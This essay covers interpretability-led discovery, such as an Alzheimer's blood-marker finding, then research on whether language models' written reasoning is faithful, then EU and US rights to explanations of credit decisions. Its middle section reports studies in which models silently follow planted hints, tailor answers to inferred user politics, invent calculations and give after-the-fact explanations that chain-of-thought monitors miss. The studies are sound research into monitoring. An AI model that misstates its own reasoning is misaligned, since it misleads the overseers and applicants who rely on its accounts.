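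Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company looked for the signal the model used. Simple classifiers could predict both methylation and fragment length from the model's internal activity, but this shows only that the information is present. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder and gradients to see what affected the diagnosis. Nine autoencoder features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

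The team then built a readable model from fragment lengths alone. They used seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which makes 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently in a group of 81 people. They tested the result on 25 people from a different study:

| Inputs to the simple model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
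| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the signal is probably more than luck. But the interval overlaps widely with those for the older measures, and 25 people are too few to rank the measures reliably. The second study, OPTIMA, was also an Oxford project, so the test provides little evidence about patients elsewhere.

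The fragment model combined with the older measures did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but the signal could also be an accident of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected, which would not carry over to a different set of samples.

On its website, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" obtained by taking apart a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The technical report calls the work an early proof of concept and says that fragment length may reflect the disease or something else that happens to go with it. The finding is still a hypothesis that needs testing, and doctors can't yet use it as a blood test. Validation in larger groups was under way when the report appeared, and GEN, a biotechnology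 news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

### From the model to the world

Goodfire could be entirely right about Pleiades and still have learned nothing about Alzheimer's. Suppose, for illustration, that the disease has no effect on fragment length, but that blood left standing before processing often shows an unusual mix of lengths. The mix appears in 70% of samples that waited and 10% of those processed promptly. If 80% of patients' samples waited but only 20% of healthy volunteers' did, the unusual mix would appear in

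- patients: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%
- volunteers: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

A model could use this difference to detect patients, and a faithful explanation would show that the model used fragment length. Here the delay is a confounder, meaning that it is associated with the disease and also affects the measurement, which makes the two look connected. Comparing only samples that had waited equally long would remove the difference, but matching patients and volunteers by age and sex, as Prima Mente did, would leave it in place.

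The risk is much smaller in chess and mathematics, where the data don't come from a clinic or police force. AlphaZero trained on the actual rules of chess, and the mathematicians computed their invariants from the knots themselves. The knot data could still mislead them by leaving out unusual knots, as the twisted strands showed.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that how much we can understand with a model is limited mainly by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. She compares two opaque networks, one that recognises skin cancer in photographs and one said to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous, so the first network can add to established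 knowledge. Nobody had comparable evidence for the second, which might have responded to grooming or to the way people pose for dating sites, and printing all its parameters would not supply that evidence.

Räz and Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that whether Sullivan is right depends on what "understanding" means. They accept her claim for a weak sense of the word, but think it fails when understanding means being able to explain why something happens, because that also requires understanding the network. If a network predicts the signature of a knot from twelve numbers and nobody knows how, its users can't explain why the knot has that signature, even if they are sure the numbers describe the knot.

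In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2023) separates finding an idea from justifying it. Scientists can take a hypothesis from an opaque model, as they can from a dream or a lucky accident, if they justify it in some other way. This fits the knot theorem well, because a reader can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

I think Sullivan is right about what makes a finding believable. The inspection itself didn't supply the decisive evidence in any of the five cases. That came from a proof, unseen puzzles, judges' records, bacterial cultures and, much less decisively, 25 further blood samples. But opacity matters earlier in the research, because researchers can't look for evidence of a link until they know which link to test. An accurate Alzheimer's model with no explanation would have left Prima Mente with a huge number of possible signals to check.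 Inspection reduced these to one that researchers could measure and test separately.

Even a link that survives testing may not be causal. Liang gives the example of economic development, where a model that predicts which countries will escape poverty is less valuable than one that identifies the causes, because only the second helps a government bring development about. Similarly, a reliable blood test based on fragment length could be useful to doctors even if fragment length played no part in causing Alzheimer's, but in that case a drug that changed fragment length might not help patients.

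### The attempts that nobody publishes

These five cases are well known because they worked, or appear to have worked. A team that inspects a model and finds only what it already knew, or a pattern that disappears in new data, has little to publish. We therefore can't estimate from these cases how often inspection succeeds.

The effect of this selection depends on how a team confirmed its result. The knot theorem has a proof, so it would be true even if mathematicians had learned nothing from a thousand other networks, though those failures would lower our expectations for the next attempt. A result from a small sample is more vulnerable. If about half of the 25 people in the Alzheimer's test had the disease, a useless classifier would score 0.78 or better a little under 1% of the time. That is reassuring for a single test planned in advance. But if a hundred teams each tested a useless signal,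 about one of them would get a result this good, and people would hear about that result and not the others.

Selection also happens within a project. Schut and colleagues report how many vectors they discarded, so readers can see that useful concepts were rare. In the symmetry project, the team tried different ways of feeding the graphs to the network. Davis asks how many of these experiments it ran and how many succeeded, because he could not find those numbers. He also points out that the two mathematical results became famous because AI was involved, which gives everyone concerned a reason to emphasise its part.

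Orgad and colleagues count the chess study as interpretability research with a specific, well-tested use, and say such work is a relatively small fraction of the literature. It may be rare because most attempts fail or because few people try. Orgad and colleagues give some reason to suspect that few people try, since journals and conferences accept new methods without any demonstrated use and often dismiss applications as mere engineering.

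Larger samples would help, and so would recording attempts before the results are known, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Agrawal and colleagues similarly registered their predictions about moral choices before running new experiments. A team with a new biomarker could publish the exact formula and cut-off before collecting blood samples.

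## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

Goodfire had to examine the internals of Pleiades to find out which signal it used. A language model can answer questions, so people often just ask it to explain its decisions. If a lender uses a language model to read loan applications, the same model can write the letter explaining a refusal. The explanation methods described earlier either run a separate procedure on the model or rely on a model simple enough to read. A language model produces the explanation itself, in fluent sentences that anyone can follow.

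Fluent writing makes a model's stated reasons plausible, but they may not be faithful to how it reached the decision. The network learned to write from human text, which contains many good reasons for refusing a loan, so it can produce one whether or not that reason affected the decision. Many researchers nevertheless treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used models' written reasoning and estimated that 244 of them presented it as a way to make a model interpretable. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

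### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Suppose the lender asks for reasoning first, and the model writes: "She owes $8,000 and has $20,000 of available credit, so her debt ratio is 40%." The 40% is now part of the text and can affect the words that follow, including "refuse". Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought.

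If the model writes "refuse" and the lender then asks why, the reasons come too late to have affected the decision. They may still be accurate, but the model writes them with the decision already in its input.

Writing the reasons first does not guarantee that they affect the answer. The network might arrive at a refusal because of the applicant's postcode and then write steps that lead to that refusal. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the written reasoning. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same without the reasoning, it did not depend on it. Answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and on most tasks larger models produced less faithful reasoning.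 The models tested dated from before 2024, and developers had not trained them to reason at length.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced what became the standard test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted something in the prompt that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. The models' answers shifted, but their stated reasons did not mention the suggestion. A typical version of the test now works like this:

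1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The researcher does not need to understand the network, because she planted the cause herself and knows what an honest account should include.

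In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. These rates are low, but reasoning models seem to do better than their predecessors. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than any of the ordinary language models they tested.

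Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They answered 498 questions, and the hints changed an answer 10,276 times. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters explained little of the difference. Young scored the same texts in two ways, once with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, and once with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models:

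| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to rules and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

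The keyword rules and Claude disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's view. The rules accept any text that refers to that view, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. The rate of acknowledgement therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

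Chance also affects the count. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it just because the prompt changed, and may switch to the hinted option by chance. Its reasoning would then be accurate without mentioning the hint, but the test would count the omission as a failure. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the 10,276 cases probably include some of these chance switches.

The gap between the reasoning and the final reply matters more to a refused applicant, who will probably see only the reply. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A lender that sends applicants only the reply may be withholding the more informative text.

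### Hints that nobody states

In ordinary use, the influences on a model are rarely as obvious as a professor's opinion. An assistant may search a user's emails, infer her politics and adjust its advice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has material that reveals a person's political leanings. The material is either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returns. It either summarises the preference or leaves the model to infer it, for example from emails.

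They measured how often an answer matched the preference without any statement in the reasoning that the model was tailoring it:

silent adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those whose reasoning announces the tailoring)

Silent adoption is the share of all answers that match a preference without the model's reasoning mentioning that it tailored the answer. If half the answers match and the reasoning mentions tailoring in 60% of those, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. All 15 models mentioned tailoring in their reasoning less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages.

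Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appeared once with each of two opposing preferences, so an answer unaffected by the preference could still match one of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only scenarios where the model took no firm position without the cue. But if documents from tools influence models less, that condition would have more coincidental matches, which could explain part of the gap.

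Asking the models to be more open had mixed results. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in contradictory answers. A model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and give a plausible argument each time. Something other than the comparison in its written reasoning must have favoured "yes".

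### When the text has to do some of the work

A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it rarely mentions the hints that influenced its answer. A network does a limited amount of computation before each token, so it can't solve a long problem in a single step. If it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, the text contains part of the computation. Using a hint such as "the answer is C" requires no intermediate results, so the model has little need to write about it.

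METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a test on this idea for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The researchers chose mathematics problems that the models could not solve and added clues to the answers. Some clues had to be worked out, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that got the right answer had almost certainly used the clue.

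In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written steps, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is more lenient than the hint test's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text passes because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is invented. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The researchers had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

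A second language model then read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. How useful this detector is depends on how common the behaviour is. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, it would catch 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be genuine. A person would still have far fewer runs to check, about 475 instead of 10,000.

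In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a related objection to the hint test. They argue that a short text cannot include everything that happens in a large network, so leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. In tests on small Llama and Gemma models, when the reasoning did not mention the hint, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer sometimes changed, which shows that the reasoning had affected it. The share of answers that changed varied widely, and for two of the three models it was usually below 20% when the hint was a professor's opinion. A 2026 version of the study includes reasoning models and reaches the same general conclusion.

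Their other main evidence is weaker. They sampled each answer many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 texts. But if each text has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 independent texts is already

1 − (1 − 0.13)<sup>16</sup> = 89%

The increase shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but this doesn't help an applicant who receives only one text, because that text will usually leave the hint out.

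### An influence that needs no step of its own

The argument from necessity has an important gap, because a task may require written steps without requiring the model to write down everything that influences its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose thyroid disease from patients' records. They counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning could not have been added to an answer the model already had.

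They removed one item from the record at a time and compared the results of 1,000 attempts. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of right answers with the item and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share without it. If the item helps, then at least this fraction of the right answers depended on it:

*R* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

If a model answers 50% of questions correctly when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, *R* is 20%. Its reasoning should then use the patient's sex in at least a fifth of the correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, the model studied most closely, *R* averaged at least 19% for sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The reasoning almost never used either one.

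Bürger and colleagues then let the model reason without knowing the patient's sex and added it only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect. The patient's sex must therefore have had most of its influence by biasing the reasoning steps as the model wrote them, even though a reader could not see that influence in the text.

The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. It also depends on the assumption that an explanation should include anything with a sizeable effect, which Zaman and Srivastava would dispute. But it is consistent with METR's result. When a model has to calculate something to use a clue, the calculation appears in its text, whereas a patient's sex can change how much weight the model gives to other facts without any separate calculation. Bürger and colleagues expect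 an influence to become visible once it needs enough consecutive steps of its own.

The lender will therefore probably see in the reasoning how the model worked out a debt ratio, but may not see that the applicant's name made it judge the rest of the form less favorably. Unequal treatment often comes from this kind of unstated influence. Bürger and colleagues count the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks among the studies in which a bias affected answers but rarely appeared in the reasoning. Changing the name and running the application again is a better test for such bias than reading the explanation.

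Even visible steps are hard to rank. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped models after each step of a mathematics solution and let them finish 50 times. They defined a step's importance as

P(same final answer, given the text with the step) − P(same final answer, given the text before it)

In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time had no effect, but the second led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged each step's importance from the text did better than a simple baseline, but much worse than the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. A necessary step can still have an importance score of zero. If the model would do the same multiplication in every attempt, writing it down doesn't change the probability of any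 final answer, even though the answer depends on it.

Findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of reasoning had decreased in its model GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an observer was less able to tell from the reasoning text what the model was doing.

### Comparing the account with the computation

The hint test shows that an explanation leaves something out, but not what the network did instead. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes circuit tracing, a method for following the network's computation. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation, built from sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then trace which features affect which others as the model produces an answer, and check the result by suppressing or activating features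 in the original network.

They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. Two parallel paths combined to give 95. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

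The model's explanation was a justification given afterwards. It described well how to add, but not how this network had added. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's descriptions of it, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, by whatever method worked. If so, the same mismatch should appear wherever human text contains a standard account of a task, as it does for loan refusals and medical diagnoses.

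Anthropic also examined the model's written reasoning. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. Anthropic cautioned that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so failing to find the claimed calculation is weaker evidence of a false explanation than finding a different calculation.

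Evidence from inside a model does not always improve on simpler methods. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's behaviour by experiment and found that interpretability tools gave no benefit on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. Circuit tracing can show that a model's explanation of its decision is wrong in a case that researchers study closely, but they cannot yet use it to check every letter a lender sends.

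### What readers make of the reasoning

Most people who see a model's reasoning can't compare it with anything, and many people don't see the reasoning itself. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that products often hide the reasoning and show a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues argue that a language model's explanations of its decisions encourage people to defer to it. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so readers begin to treat the system as able to deliberate. Lack and colleagues do not think this is enough to cause deference, since people would not trust just anyone who can deliberate to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe that the system is better informed or more intelligent than they are, and computers'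 reputation for precision encourages that belief.

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. The closest is a set of experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, which compared several formats, including explanations written by a language model. According to Lack and colleagues, lay participants who saw these explanations showed more automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This difference makes sense because physicians, unlike lay participants, can check the explanation against what they know about skin disease.

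Expertise does not fully protect people from being misled by explanations. In an earlier study that Lack and colleagues describe, many participants failed to notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Faithful reasoning would not solve this problem, because an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong diagnosis can still persuade a doctor to accept that diagnosis.

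Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons. For medicine, they prefer the kind of evidence used for drugs. Doctors may prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works if good trials show that patients benefit. Trials are better evidence that a system is reliable, but they don't show whether it has misread a particular patient's record. A sentence such as "the scan from March shows no growth" can help a doctor find such an error, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision, because she can easily check it. But people often don't check. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI-written search summaries in which fewer than 1% of users clicked through to the sources.

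## What must people be told about decisions made about them?

The law often requires a company that refuses someone credit to give reasons, although Lack and colleagues want developers to discourage people from asking language models for reasons. In the European Union, data protection law entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the United States, lenders must tell applicants their reasons for refusing credit.

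### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit scores. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

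The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. When it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the outcome. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules apply to Dun & Bradstreet even though the operator refused the contract, because the Court had held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it relies heavily on it.

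Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. CK had good reason to doubt the information because it contradicted the refusal. She would have had much less reason to doubt a false account that matched it.

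The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

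The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Sending the person a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step of the calculation, because she has to understand the reasons before she can contest them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how.

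The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A clear, convincing letter would fail this requirement if its reasons had no connection to the score. The lender would probably meet it by publishing its four-number scorecard with a worked example, since the Court objected to complex formulas, not to all formulas.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that no country may settle the question in advance like this. A company that claims a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit what she receives, but it should not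 be a reason to withhold everything. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

The conflict is real for simple models. The scorecard contains four numbers, so four applicants who differed enough and knew their own features and scores could pool this information and solve for the whole formula. A neural network would be much harder to copy.

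Showing the information to a court can also help establish whether an explanation matches the software. CK could not check this herself, but an expert with access to the software could do so by running it. The dispute must first reach that stage, however. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to tell her.

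### The AI Act and its uncertain start date

If a loan officer reads the network's score and then decides for herself, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit assessment, hiring and critical infrastructure, but Article 86 does not apply to critical infrastructure.

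The organisation must explain "the role of the AI system" in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The lender might say that the network estimated a 50% risk, that its limit is 20%, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. That explains the network's role but not how it reached the 50% estimate, and the wording of Article 86 does not clearly require more. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that the right matters only when the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation.

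It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* applies the later date only to three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has no date of its own, so on a literal reading the right has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026.

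A lender could reply that Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The literal reading, that the right applies before then, seems somewhat stronger because the legislators listed the sections they were postponing and did not include Article 86. But an applicant who relied on that reading would be taking a risk.

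Under Article 111, set out in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduced its network in 2026 and left its design unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation.

For now, an applicant refused by a computer alone has a much stronger claim under the GDPR. That could also change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in the same package as the postponement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes those amendments as still under negotiation.

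### American credit notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, give people refused credit in the United States a right to the specific, principal reasons. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But it can give a reason as brief as "debt ratio", without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

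The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons from a credit score, and describes two acceptable methods. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. For the applicant who scored 52 on the scorecard, with invented averages, the comparison looks like this:

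| | This applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Account age | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Late payments | −20 | −8 | −8 |
| Debt ratio | −20 | −24 | −6 |
| Score | 52 | 60 | 78 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant scored 12 points lower on late payments and 4 points higher on debt, so the notice would mention only late payments. Compared with all applicants, she scored 14 points lower on debt and 12 points lower on late payments, so the notice would list debt first. Both notices would be accurate and lawful. Feature attributions depend on the point of comparison in the same way.

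In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a 2023 circular that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form when it does not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should check that it still stands. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing guidance does not remove it.

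### What current methods can supply

A lender with a readable model can meet all these duties easily. A lender with a neural network can list the data it used, but explaining the procedure is harder. For the network that refuses only people with both a low income and a high debt ratio, Shapley values gave both features credit for an applicant's refusal but did not show her that only the combination mattered. Other methods divided the credit differently, so a lender that sends her one set of figures has chosen one of several explanations for the refusal.

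The lender could instead run the network on altered copies of her application and send her the results:

| Change to the application | Result |
|---|---|
| Income of $30,000 instead of $27,000 | Approved |
| Debt ratio of 35% instead of 40% | Approved |
| Accounts ten years older | Refused |
| No late payments | Refused |

This is the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested, and the lender can be certain that each row is true of its network. An applicant could understand the table without knowing what a network is. She would also learn that clearing up her late payments would not have helped, which a single counterfactual would not have shown. The table still isn't a complete account of the procedure, because somebody has to choose which changes to try, and combinations of changes could have different effects.

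### Why an attribution cannot show that a decision was wrong

Suppose two applicants have identical files, each showing two late payments. One applicant did pay late, but a clerk entered the other's late payments by mistake. An attribution method uses only the file and the model, so it gives both applicants the same explanation. The second applicant can use it to find the mistake, but only because she knows she didn't pay late, which the file doesn't show.

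A mistake in the model is harder for her to find. Late payments might predict default in general but not among people who paid late while in hospital. The scorecard would still subtract twenty points from such an applicant, and even a perfectly faithful attribution would show only that subtraction. To learn whether it is a mistake, someone would need the repayment records of similar borrowers. Those records may not exist, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bail researchers had the same problem with defendants whom judges had jailed.

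Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that current methods mostly describe how a system reached its output, while the people affected also need a justification. "Late payments lowered your score by twenty points" is a description. A justification might be that 30% of past borrowers with a similar record failed to repay, and that the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%. The applicant can dispute each part of this by asking how similar those borrowers were to her, or whether 20% is a reasonable limit.

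This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its distinction between describing a decision and justifying it is sound. The legal duties do not clearly require a lender to show that its decision was right. However, a lender can write a persuasive justification as easily as a persuasive description, so a justification helps the applicant only if she, or somebody acting for her, can check the figures.

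### When a counterfactual is bad advice

The scorecard gave our applicant 52 points, and she needed 60. She owes $8,000 and has $20,000 of available credit, so her debt ratio is 40%. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 24%, which would have raised her score by eight points. That is true of the refused application, but she could lower her ratio to 24% and still be refused a loan, or get one she can't repay.

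*Changing one input can change another.* She has three accounts with an average age of six years. She opens a fourth with a limit of $20,000, which doubles her available credit and lowers her debt ratio to 20%, better than the lender asked for. But the new account also lowers the average age of her accounts to four and a half years. Her new score is

80 + 2 × 4.5 − 10 × 2 − 0.5 × 20 = 59

and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual assumed that her accounts would stay the same age.

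*The lender may replace the model.* Suppose she pays off $3,200 instead, by saving $400 a month for eight months. Her debt ratio falls to 24%, and her accounts are now eight months older, so the old scorecard would give her about 61. But the lender has since retrained it on newer data, and a late payment now takes off 12 points instead of 10, so she scores about 57. A search for the smallest change that works puts her right at the cut-off, so even a small revision to the scorecard can undo the advice. The lender could suggest a larger change to leave some margin, or promise to honour its advice for a year.

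*The score can improve without the loan becoming any safer.* She could also ask her bank to double the limits on her existing cards. Her accounts stay the same age, her debt ratio falls to 20%, and she scores 62. She gets the loan, although she owes as much as before and earns no more. If her real chance of default was 25% when the lender refused her, it is still 25%, and the advice has got her a loan she may not be able to repay. If many applicants do the same, the debt ratio will predict repayment less well, and the next model will probably give it less weight.

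Paying off the debt might have made her a safer borrower, while raising her limits did not, but the scorecard treats the two alike. A lender needs evidence about what causes people to default to know which changes reduce risk. Without that evidence, it can still calculate a counterfactual from the model, but it should not present the result as advice.

### Fewer appeals

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of explaining a decision is to let people exercise their right to contest it. An experiment publicised in 2026 suggests that explanations can also make people less inclined to contest. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from the Irish business school UCD Smurfit School, describes the research by the school and Trinity College Dublin. In the experiment, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had used AI to help decide a case against them. Some read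 an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some read neither.

On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of the process and 4.33 with an account of the recommendation. All three groups still leaned towards appealing, and a difference of less than a point on a scale of intentions doesn't show how many real litigants would drop an appeal.

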